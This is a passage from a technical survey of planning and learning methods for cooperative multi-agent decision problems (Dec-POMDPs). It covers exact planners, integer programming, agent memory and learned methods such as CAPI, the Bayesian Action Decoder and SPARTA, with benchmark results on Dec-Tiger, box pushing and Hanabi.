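| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 5 | 900 | 900 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 4 | 60 | 70 |
| Meeting on a small grid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Hotel booking | 16 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Firefighting | 432 | 4 | 6 (but not 5) | 6 |

These limits exclude the time spent computing the upper bounds, which ranged from under a second to hours. For most of the problems, the bounds stopped the planner from going further.

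The broadcast problem is easy, so the horizon of 900 is less impressive than it looks. All of an agent's histories merge into one, so the two agents that share the channel can follow a fixed timetable and ignore what they observe. The coordinator therefore has only four joint prescriptions at every step.

In Firefighting, no histories merged for horizons up to five, and the last decision of the five-step problem had 256 combinations of local states. With a sixth step, merging reduced the combinations at the last decision from 1,024 to an average of 10, and GMAA*-ICE finished in 0.07 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the five-step problem. Earlier prescriptions determine which histories can merge, so a longer game can be easier if the search concentrates on policies that make many histories equivalent.

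### Leaving the table to an integer program

After merging the histories it can, a planner still has to fill in the table that assigns an action to each one. Suppose there are two agents, and the current belief and the alpha vector for what follows are fixed. Let $g(\theta_1, \theta_2, a_1, a_2)$ be the probability that the agents have histories $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, multiplied by the expected current and future reward if they then take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. The best joint prescription maximizes the sum of $g$ over all pairs of histories.

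An integer program can express this with yes-or-no variables. Let $x_i(\theta_i, a_i)$ be 1 if agent $i$'s prescription assigns action $a_i$ to history $\theta_i$, and 0 otherwise. Each history gets exactly one action. Let $y(\theta_1, \theta_2, a_1, a_2)$ be 1 if the agents take this pair of actions after this pair of histories. The program is then

$$\max \sum g(\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1,a_2)\, y(\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1,a_2)$$

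subject to

$$\sum_{a_2} y(\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1,a_2) = x_1(\theta_1,a_1), \qquad \sum_{a_1} y(\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1,a_2) = x_2(\theta_2,a_2).$$

The two conditions force each agent to take the same action in a given local state, whatever its partner has seen.

For the ten-symbol version of the bit-naming game, this program has 200 $x$ variables and 10,000 $y$ variables, compared with $10^{20}$ joint prescriptions. Standard software first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and gives an upper bound. It then fixes some variables to 0 or 1, solves the program again, and drops any branch whose bound is too low.

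In this game, the first bound is enough to prove that a joint prescription is optimal. The team wins with symbols $b_1$ and $b_2$ only if agent 1 says $b_2$, so the winning $y$ variable for that pair is at most $x_1(b_1, b_2)$. For each of agent 1's ten symbols, the $x_1$ values add up to 1. The winning $y$ variables for all 100 pairs therefore add up to at most 10, so the team can win at most 10% of the time. Once the software finds a joint prescription that wins 10% of the time, it has proved that none is better.

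The bound obtained by allowing fractional values is often too high, and the software then has to branch. Choosing the best joint prescription at a single belief is NP-hard, so some integer programs will take exponential time however good the software is.

Dibangoye and colleagues combined integer programs with merged histories in FB-HSVI, a version of HSVI that searches over occupancy states (the coordinator's beliefs when nothing is public). It got much further than GMAA*-ICE. On Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 100, it found a policy worth 170.90, which nobody seems to have improved on by more than 0.01. FB-HSVI is meant to get within 0.01 of the optimum, but it doesn't always do so. With a horizon of 20, it found a policy worth 28.75, and a later planner found one worth 30.37.

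### Fixing one entry at a time

Planners can also avoid a node with billions of children by making the search tree deeper. In small-step multi-agent A*, which Koops and co-authors introduced in 2023, each branch fixes one agent's action in one local state. The search goes through the steps in order, the agents within each step, and the local states of each agent.

The tree for the bit-naming game has four levels with two choices at each: what agent 1 says if it sees 0, what it says if it sees 1, and the same for agent 2. Suppose the upper bound assumes that every decision still open can use both bits. The bound starts at 1, falls to 3/4 once agent 1 has one entry, and falls to 1/2 once it has both. If the search then happens to try "say your own bit" first, the bound stays at 1/2 as the search fills in agent 2's two entries. The search stops with a joint prescription worth 1/2, after evaluating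 2 of the 16 complete joint prescriptions.

In the ten-symbol version, each entry that the search fixes for agent 1 lowers the bound by 0.09, from 1 at the start to 0.1 when all ten are fixed. The optimal value is also 0.1, so the search has to extend all 1,111,111,111 partial rules for agent 1 before it can stop. That is about 90 billion times fewer than the number of joint prescriptions, but it is still far too much work for this game. A bound that let less information through would avoid most of it.

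*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) avoids listing every joint prescription by giving up the guarantee of an optimal policy. The agents remember only their last few observations (at most three in the experiments), and the planner merges these short memories when this causes no further loss. The planner also limits how many partial policies it extends for each step of the game and drops those that have fallen behind. To rank the rest, it looks only a few steps ahead and uses a crude estimate for everything later.

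A second search measures how much this might have lost. It lets the agents see the true state every few steps, which gives an upper bound on what the real team can achieve. These are the results for a horizon of 100, with the best upper bound known for each problem:

| Problem | Value of the policy found | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 234.1 | 265.7 | 11.9% |
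| Dec-Tiger | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17.2% |

In box pushing, two robots can each push a small box alone or push a large one together for a much bigger reward. The policy for this problem is within 1% of optimal and took under seven minutes to find. In the other two rows, it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the policy and how much from the bound. On Mars rovers, part of it certainly comes from the policy, since FB-HSVI had found a better one, worth 249.9. On Dec-Tiger, I suspect the bound is loose, because an occasional look at the state would tell the agents exactly where the tiger is.

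### Choosing for one agent at a time

In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, the coordinator chooses one agent's whole prescription at a time, rather than a single entry. It chooses agent 1's prescription, then agent 2's, and so on, taking the earlier choices into account. Only the planning is sequential; during play, the agents still act simultaneously and see nothing extra. Planning in this order doesn't lower the best achievable value. With two agents, for example, the maximum over all joint prescriptions equals the maximum over agent 1's prescriptions of the maximum over agent 2's.

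The benefit is that a backup no longer has to search through whole prescriptions. Suppose it is agent $i$'s turn. Take the occupancy state $\eta(s,\theta)$, which now also records the choices already made in this step, and one alpha vector for everything that follows. Let $\beta(s,\theta,a)$ be the expected reward from here on if agent $i$ takes action $a$ and the rest goes as the vector assumes. A prescription $\delta$ for agent $i$ is then worth

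$$\sum_{\theta_i} \Big[ \sum_{s,\,\theta_{-i}} \eta(s,\theta)\, \beta(s,\theta,\delta(\theta_i)) \Big].$$

Each entry $\delta(\theta_i)$ appears in only one bracket, so the planner can pick the best action for each local state separately. It does this for every stored alpha vector and keeps the best result. In the ten-symbol game, this takes 100 evaluations per vector, one for each symbol-answer pair. Backup time is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of vectors.

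This works for the same reason as in assistance games, except that here the alpha vector fixes the plans of the agents that have yet to choose. A backup can then be polynomial even though choosing the best joint prescription is NP-hard, because the difficulty now lies in the number of vectors.

In the bit-naming game, each vector at agent 1's turn stands for one of agent 2's four rules. If the planner has stored all four, it finds the best reply to each and gets the correct value of 1/2. If it has stored only "always say 0", every reply is worth 1/4, and it has no information about the better convention. In the ten-symbol game, agent 2 has $10^{10}$ rules, and storing a vector for each would bring back much of the problem of listing every joint prescription.

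The planner in the experiments, a version of the oSARSA algorithm, stores just one vector per turn. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes tries a prescription from a random or very simple policy, and sometimes accepts a change that makes the team slightly worse off. It approaches the optimum given unlimited time, but has no guarantee after an hour.

### What an hour on one core achieved

The experiments compared this planner with a version of oSARSA that chose for all agents at once by integer programming. Each run had one processor core, 16 GB of memory and one hour, and the figures are the best of three runs. With two agents and a horizon of 100, the results were:

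| Problem | One agent at a time | All agents at once | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.78 |
| Meeting on a small grid | 78.37 | 78.31 | 75.92 |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 94.35 | out of time | 94.24 |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | out of time | 249.92 |
| Box pushing | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | not available |

Box pushing has the widest margin, but 2366.21 is not the optimum either, since Koops and colleagues had already found a policy worth 2433.5.

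Larger teams separate the two versions more clearly:

| Team | Horizon | One agent at a time | All agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 3 agents | 10 | 11.29 | out of time |
| Dec-Tiger, 5 agents | 2 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Dec-Tiger, 5 agents | 4 | 3.84 | out of time |
| Small grid, 4 agents | 10 | 4.09 | out of time |
| Recycling, 5 agents | 10 | 133.84 | 133.84 |
| Recycling, 7 agents | 10 | 185.50 | out of time |

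At the fourth decision in five-agent Dec-Tiger, each agent has eight possible histories, so there are $3^{40}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, joint prescriptions. Choosing one agent's prescription at a time takes 120 evaluations per vector, even without merging.

### Did the longer runs reach the optimum?

For five agents on Dec-Tiger, the reported value rises to 3.84 at a horizon of four, falls to −0.16 at six and −5.43 at eight, then rises to 2.41 at ten. Some decline is possible in principle because the agents must act at every step, and the team loses 2 if they all listen.

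A fall to −5.43 is too large, though. The team could follow the four-step policy and then listen four times, which would be worth 3.84 − 8 = −4.16. It could do much better by playing the four-step policy twice and ignoring, in the second half, everything it heard in the first. The game treats left and right alike, so the second half is worth at least 3.84 as well, provided the designer may swap left and right in the policy if the tiger is more likely to be on one side by then. Joining shorter policies in this way gives a minimum for the optimal value:

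| Horizon | Reported value | Value from joining shorter policies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.16 | 3.84 − 4.00 = −0.16 |
| 8 | −5.43 | 3.84 + 3.84 = 7.68 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 3.84 + 3.84 − 4.00 = 3.68 |

The runs with horizons of eight and ten therefore missed the optimum, the horizon-eight run by at least 13 points. The horizon-six run only matched the minimum, so it may have missed the optimum too. In these larger games, "solved" means only that the planner returned a policy within the hour, whether or not it was optimal.

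### Where the exponential growth went

This is consistent with the theorem that planning for a team is NEXP-complete. A backup takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but that size grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents. For five agents on Dec-Tiger, the occupancy state has 65,536 entries at the fourth decision and about $7 \times 10^{13}$ at the tenth. Storing the entries for the tenth decision would take more than 500 terabytes, so a planner can reach it only if many histories merge or if it leaves some out. If all five agents had only listened, merging would reduce the entries at the tenth decision to 200,000.

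The number of turns also grows. Five agents with ten decisions each give the planner 50 choices to make in sequence. This growth matters less. The longer sequence hardly slowed the planner in the two-agent experiments, but adding agents did slow it. With six agents on Dec-Tiger and a horizon of ten, the planner ran out of time. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* attributes this mainly to the size of the game's own tables. Six agents have 729 joint actions and 64 joint observations, so even loading the problem is slow.

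### Giving each agent a small memory

Histories grow as the game goes on, so a designer can stop agents from remembering them in full. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives each agent a memory with a fixed number of settings. At each step, the agent uses its latest observation and current setting to choose an action and a new setting. With two possible observations and four settings, an agent has eight local states at every step, however long the game lasts.

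Their planner is a form of alternating maximization. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the memory, but like other such methods, it can get stuck at a poor joint policy. Two additions help it find better policies.

The first makes the planner optimistic. Instead of the expected reward $E[X]$, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards. The constant $\lambda$ starts above zero and shrinks to zero during planning, at which point the formula becomes the ordinary expected reward. Suppose two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 starts out choosing $a$ 90% of the time, agent 1 expects 0.8 from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$, so it chooses $a$ and the team settles for 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives about 1.9 for $a$ and 3.7 for $b$. Agent 1 therefore chooses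 $b$, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6.

The second addition mixes each new policy with the old one, so that no action disappears too early. Each addition seems to work well only with the other. On box pushing with a horizon of 100 and two memory settings, the planner reached a value of 2352.18 with both and no more than 771.35 when either was missing.

Optimism makes no difference in the bit-naming game because the only payoffs are 0 and 1, so a higher chance of winning is better for any $\lambda$. The random starting policy does help. If agent 2 is even slightly more likely to say 0 after seeing 0 than after seeing 1, agent 1's best reply is to say its own bit, and agent 2 then does the same. The search gets stuck at 1/4 only if agent 2's answer doesn't depend on its bit.

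### Large problems that need little memory

Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of memory settings. An agent with one setting has no memory, and it can use only its latest observation and the step number. With a horizon of 100, the teams earned:

| Problem | States | 1 setting | 2 settings | 3 settings | 4 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 |
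| Box pushing | 100 | 2228.57 | 2352.18 | 2410.70 | 2421.33 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | not tested |

Memory matters most on Dec-Tiger, which has two states. Agents without memory lose heavily there, and even agents with four memory settings fall well short of the 170.91 that other planners reached. On Mars rovers, agents without memory come within about 1% of the best policy in these comparisons. On box pushing, they get about 91% of the upper bound, which is more than the integer-programming version of oSARSA achieved in an hour with access to full histories.

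In box pushing, each observation gives a robot nearly all the information it needs for its next move. The robot moves forward if the space ahead is empty, turns towards the large box when it meets the other robot, and pushes when it sees the box. If one robot's wheels slip and the two fail to meet, the step number and latest observation are still enough for that robot to turn round and push its small box instead. In Dec-Tiger, a single sound is too unreliable, so an agent that cannot count sounds cannot judge when to open a door.

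The number of states is a poor measure of how hard a team problem is, as counting prescriptions suggests and these experiments confirm. Sinha and colleagues call for new test problems that require more memory, because several of the large problems now in use can be played very well or almost perfectly without memory.

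## What do learned and sampled methods give up to reach larger games?

The planners built for teams store tables of histories and prescriptions, which become too large when each agent has many possible local states. A neural network can replace such a table because it computes each entry on demand. Networks have extended the coordinator's approach to games as large as Hanabi, a card game in which a player can have nearly 10 million possible local states. But with networks, the approach is no longer guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

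### Drawing a prescription one entry at a time

An ordinary policy network would need one output for each of the coordinator's joint prescriptions. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by choosing each entry of a prescription independently. At belief $b$, joint prescription $\Gamma$ then has probability

$$P(\Gamma \mid b) = \prod_{i} \prod_{s_i} \pi(\Gamma_i(s_i) \mid b, s_i),$$

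where the products run over the agents $i$ and their possible local states $s_i$. The network takes the public information and one local state as input, and outputs a probability for each action in that local state. Storing the whole distribution takes $|A| \times N \times |S|$ numbers instead of $|A|^{N|S|}$. For two players with 12 items and 12 words who speak at the same moment, that is 288 numbers instead of $7.9 \times 10^{25}$.

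The belief update depends on the joint prescription, so the agents must all draw the same one. To do this, they agree on a random seed before the game and use it for every draw. The shared seed also lets them explore without adding noise to their messages. If agent 1 randomizes privately and announces its true bit 75% of the time, a partner who hears "0" is only 75% sure of the bit. When the agents use the shared seed to draw agent 1's rule, the partner knows the rule and learns the bit for certain whenever the rule assigns different words to 0 and 1.

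### What independent entries lose

The factored distribution can still put all its weight on any single joint prescription, including the best one, but it cannot represent most mixtures of them. In the bit-naming game, the coordinator could toss a public coin and have both agents say their own bits on heads and the opposite bits on tails. The team would then win half the time. Each entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under this mixture. A factored distribution with the same probabilities for each entry makes all 16 joint prescriptions equally likely, so the team wins only 1/4 of the time.

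This matters for learning by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If agent 1 says its own bit with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$, the team wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big].$$

At $p = q = 1/2$, a small change in either number alone makes no difference, so exact gradient ascent never leaves this point. With a separate probability for each of the 16 joint prescriptions, the gradient would immediately favour the two good conventions. Random noise in training usually solves the problem here, since a small push towards either convention is enough.

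Game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite has a more serious trap. Each of two players gets one of two cards. Player 1 chooses A, B or C in public, and player 2 then answers a, b or c. B is safe: the team earns 8 if player 2 answers b and 4 otherwise, whatever the cards are. A and C can earn 10, but usually only if player 2 can work out player 1's card. If player 2 answers as well as possible, player 1's prescriptions have these values:

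| With card I, player 1 chooses | A with card II | B with card II | C with card II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the coordinator has chosen A with card I and B with card II, which is worth 9. Changing the entry for card I alone gives 8 or 9, and changing the entry for card II alone gives 5 or 7.5. The coordinator has to change both entries to reach 10, so a method that improves one entry at a time can stop at 9.

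### Searching over sampled prescriptions

Sokota and colleagues designed their 2021 algorithm, CAPI (cooperative approximate policy iteration), to escape such traps by comparing whole joint prescriptions. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. It takes the current belief as input. Since past prescriptions were deterministic, the public record plus a yes-or-no mark for each local state, showing whether the agent could still be in it, is enough to reconstruct the belief.
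2. A factored policy gives a probability for each action in each local state.
3. CAPI draws $K$ joint prescriptions from this policy, or takes the $K$ most likely ones. The experiments used $K = 10{,}000$.
4. It scores each one by its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next belief, which a second network estimates.
5. It trains the policy towards the joint prescription with the highest score, and the value network towards that score.
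6. It plays the joint prescription with the highest score, or a random one from the sample when exploring.

In Trade Comm, two players must identify each other's item and request the right swap. Ten thousand samples cover only a tiny fraction of the $12^{12}$ prescriptions for player 1's word, but if they were uniform, they would have a 42% chance of including at least one that gives every item a different word. Once the words have revealed both items, only 20,736 combinations of final requests matter, and 10,000 uniform samples would include the winning one 38% of the time. Training then makes the good entries more likely in later samples.

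Sokota and colleagues compared CAPI with five algorithms that learn in the original game. The first row of the table gives the results for tabular Q-learning, run on the public POMDPs of the Tiny Hanabi games. "Solved" here means the algorithm found an optimal joint policy.

| Algorithm | Tiny Hanabi games solved, of 6 | Trade Comm runs solved, of 32 | Abstracted Tiny Bridge runs solved, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
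| Q-learning on the public POMDP | 6 | not run | not run |
| CAPI | not run | 30 | 18 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Value decomposition networks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified action decoder | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent Q-learning | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent actor-critic with a central critic | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Abstracted Tiny Bridge has over 50,000 states. Its two players each hold one of 12 possible hands, and their bids both signal those hands and choose the contract. CAPI missed the optimum in two runs of Trade Comm but came close in both.

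CAPI needed 2,000 episodes of Trade Comm, while the other five algorithms had 24 hours and up to 100 million episodes. These episode counts are not comparable because each CAPI episode follows every public branch of the game and scores 10,000 joint prescriptions at each decision. CAPI also needs the game's rules to compute beliefs and rewards, whereas the other algorithms learn from play alone. Garrido-Merchán similarly notes that the exact conversion to occupancy states requires the transition and observation probabilities, so it is a planning tool that can be used for learning only under further assumptions.

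### Learning without a coordinator

In independent learning, each agent estimates the values of its actions in its local states and treats its teammates as part of the environment. It never computes a public belief or a prescription. For all of Trade Comm, two independent Q-learners need about half a million table entries, while the coordinator can have to choose among $6.3 \times 10^{51}$ joint prescriptions at the last step alone.

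In learned and sampled methods, an agent's values are correct only while its teammates' policies stay the same. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) calls part of this difficulty the backward dependence problem, because the value of a late move can depend on policies used earlier in the game.

When both agents learn at once, each can lower the team's payoff by responding to the other's old policy. Suppose in the bit-naming game, agent 1 says its own bit with probability 0.6 and agent 2 does so with probability 0.45. The team wins 24.5% of the time. Agent 1's best reply to agent 2 is to say the opposite bit, and agent 2's best reply to agent 1 is to say its own. If both switch to their best replies at the same time, the team never wins. If both do this again, they swap policies and the team still never wins.

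Taking turns avoids this cycle, but that is alternating maximization, which often gets stuck at a poor joint policy, as Tian, Gong and Jiang note in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*. Independent learners can get stuck too, as in game E. At first, player 2 answers at random, so on average B earns 5.3, A earns 3.3, and C earns at most 3.3. Player 1 therefore learns to choose B, player 2 learns to answer b, and the team earns 8. Player 2 then gets no practice at interpreting A and C, which the team would need to earn 10.

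Value decomposition networks train the agents together on the shared reward but split the team's value into a sum with one term per agent, which avoids a search through joint actions. In the bit-naming game, however, if both agents explore uniformly, the average reward is 1/4 whatever bit an agent has and whatever it says. The best-fitting sum is therefore the same for every choice and gives the agents no basis for choosing a convention. In Trade Comm, this method barely did better than the 1/144 that a team can achieve without coordinating, and Sokota and colleagues suggest that the additive assumption may be why.

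### The Bayesian Action Decoder

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores up to 25 points. On each turn, a player gives a hint about a teammate's cards, plays a card or discards one. Hints are limited, so players benefit from conventions that make a hint or a discard convey more than its literal meaning.

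With two players, there are $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of starting hands. With 20 actions and nearly 10 million local states, the number of prescriptions available to a player has about 13 million digits. CAPI cannot handle a game this large because it needs an explicit entry for every local state. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), by Foerster and colleagues, calculates only the entries it needs.

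BAD also approximates the belief. It keeps a separate probability distribution for each of the ten card positions, which takes about 260 numbers. To update the belief after an action, it samples possible hands and checks which ones would have produced that action under the current prescription. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 samples per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

Treating the cards as independent is wrong even in simple games, since two players cannot both hold the only red 5. The resulting probabilities may not match any possible distribution over whole hands. BAD partly corrects for this by repeatedly adjusting each card's probabilities to account for which cards are likely to be elsewhere.

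BAD averaged 24.17 points, about nine more than earlier published learning agents, and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. It learned its own conventions. For example, after a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner played its newest card next in over 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information came from conventions rather than from the literal hints and card counts.

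On a small game with two cards and three actions, an exact version of BAD did better than ordinary gradient-based learning. But Sokota and colleagues report that BAD cannot solve game E, whose best policy a person can find by hand in a few minutes. A high score in Hanabi is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the best conventions.

### Searching while the others follow a fixed policy

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents SPARTA, a method that improves an existing joint policy, called the blueprint, during play. In its simplest form, only one agent searches, and the others follow the blueprint. The searching agent therefore faces a POMDP in which it chooses among about 20 actions rather than among joint prescriptions. For each action, it samples possible hands, simulates the rest of the game under the blueprint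 and averages the scores.

Two agents cannot both do this independently, because each would interpret the other's moves as if they came from the blueprint and would form wrong beliefs. In the multi-agent version, every agent also repeats the search its partner just did. It has to do so for every local state the partner could be in, because it does not know the actual one.

This again requires filling in a whole prescription. SPARTA reduces the computation by waiting, because later public information often rules out most of those local states. Until few enough remain, only the agent that searched can search again, while the other follows the blueprint. With a limit of 10,000 local states, the team searched on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one player ever searched, but a game took about 90 core-hours instead of 2.

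| Policy in two-player Hanabi | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| BAD, scoring 0 for games lost through three mistakes | 23.92 | 58.6% |
| Simplified action decoder | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| The same, with one agent searching | 24.53 | 71.1% |
| The same, with both agents searching | 24.61 | 75.5% |

Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than $2T\Delta|A|/\sqrt{n}$, where $T$ is the length of the game, $\Delta$ is the range of possible scores, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $n$ is the number of simulations per move. The bound is very loose. For a 65-move game of Hanabi with 10,000 simulations per move, it allows a loss of up to 650 points, although the maximum score is 25. The measured gains are much better evidence that the search helps.

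Even with unlimited simulations, the theorem guarantees only a policy at least as good as the blueprint. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which that guarantee is not enough. Alice is on a balcony, and Bob stands below next to a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice knows which. Bob sees whether she jumps before he decides whether to pull the lever.

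If the blueprint has Alice never jump and Bob never pull the lever, neither can do better by changing alone. The best policy is for Alice to jump only if there is a trampoline, and for Bob to pull the lever only if she jumps. Hu and colleagues found that leading learning algorithms mostly ended up with the blueprint's safe policy. Their method, IMPROVISED, finds the best policy by searching over pairs of changes, each with one unusual action by Alice and one response by Bob. IMPROVISED keeps the number of pairs manageable by not letting Bob's response depend on his private information.

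### Small changes by every agent

Listing every joint policy soon becomes impossible as a method searches further ahead. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that two Hanabi players have about $20^{20}$ joint policies for one move each. Its method, RL search, instead adjusts the blueprint's network during play.

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, went further and dropped the public belief. In their method, mirror descent search, an agent estimates the value $q(a)$ of each action only for the local state it is actually in. It then changes the blueprint's probabilities $\pi(a)$ to

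$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\eta q(a)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the new policy moves from the old one. In the bit-naming example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.45, with small steps agent 2 starts to favour its own bit before agent 1 stops favouring its own. Repeated updates then lead both agents to say their own bits, and the team wins half the time. Large steps reproduce the switch that makes the team lose every time.

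The accompanying theorem guarantees that the team's expected reward does not fall if every agent makes this update in every local state, the step is small enough, and the values are exact. The reward rises unless the policy is already a local optimum, so the method could still get stuck at 8 in game E. The theorem does not cover the way the agents play Hanabi, where they take the updated policy's most likely action instead of sampling from it.

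The next table compares average scores in ordinary Hanabi, where each player holds five cards, and in a variant with seven cards and fewer hints. The times are per move.

| Method | 5 cards | 7 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | about 24.2 | about 23.7 |
| SPARTA, one agent searching | 24.57 (3 s) | 24.17 (1 s) |
| SPARTA, both agents searching | 24.61 (450 s) | cannot run |
| RL search, both agents searching | 24.62 (180 s) | 24.18 (310 s) |
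| Mirror descent search | 24.62 (2 s) | 24.28 (2 s) |

With five cards, the scores in the last three rows are too close to separate, but mirror descent search takes about a hundredth of the time. With seven cards, there are too many histories to list, and mirror descent search scores highest. It does not compute what the agent would have done in every other local state, which takes up most of the public-belief methods' running time.

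### How large the games are now

Learned methods have been able to play two-player Hanabi since 2018, and it is still a standard large test. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes its state space as one of the largest among Dec-POMDP benchmarks. Newer networks represent beliefs better. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) uses a belief network with about 7 million parameters that predicts hidden cards one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier predictions. It can therefore represent dependencies between cards that BAD's separate probabilities leave out.

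Other recent work simplifies the coordinator's problem by restricting what is hidden. In *ACPO* (2026), the agents choose in sequence, and each considers the probabilities with which earlier agents picked their actions, but not the actions themselves. This resembles planning for one agent at a time, except that the sequence starts from the state of the environment, not from private histories. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) studies teams that share information, including cases where one agent's private information contains another's. It replaces the exact common-information model with an approximation that has bounded error.

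Methods that use the coordinator's belief without such approximations have not scaled to games as large as Hanabi. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the common-information approach works only for small environments. They left it out of their experiments because the published results covered only small problems with short horizons.

Researchers can check whether a policy is optimal in Trade Comm and Tiny Hanabi, but not in full Hanabi. Some shuffles make a perfect score of 25 impossible, and Lerer and colleagues note that nobody knows the highest possible average. Foerster and colleagues cite a best known score of 24.9 for players who cheat by looking at their own cards, but that score comes from a particular strategy and is not a proven upper bound.

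With five players, at least, there is clear evidence that learned policies fall short. The simplified action decoder scored 23.01, or 23.91 with one agent searching. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists a score of 24.94 for a hand-written strategy with search, which uses modular arithmetic to pack instructions for every teammate into a single hint. The learning algorithm therefore failed to find a convention worth at least one more point.
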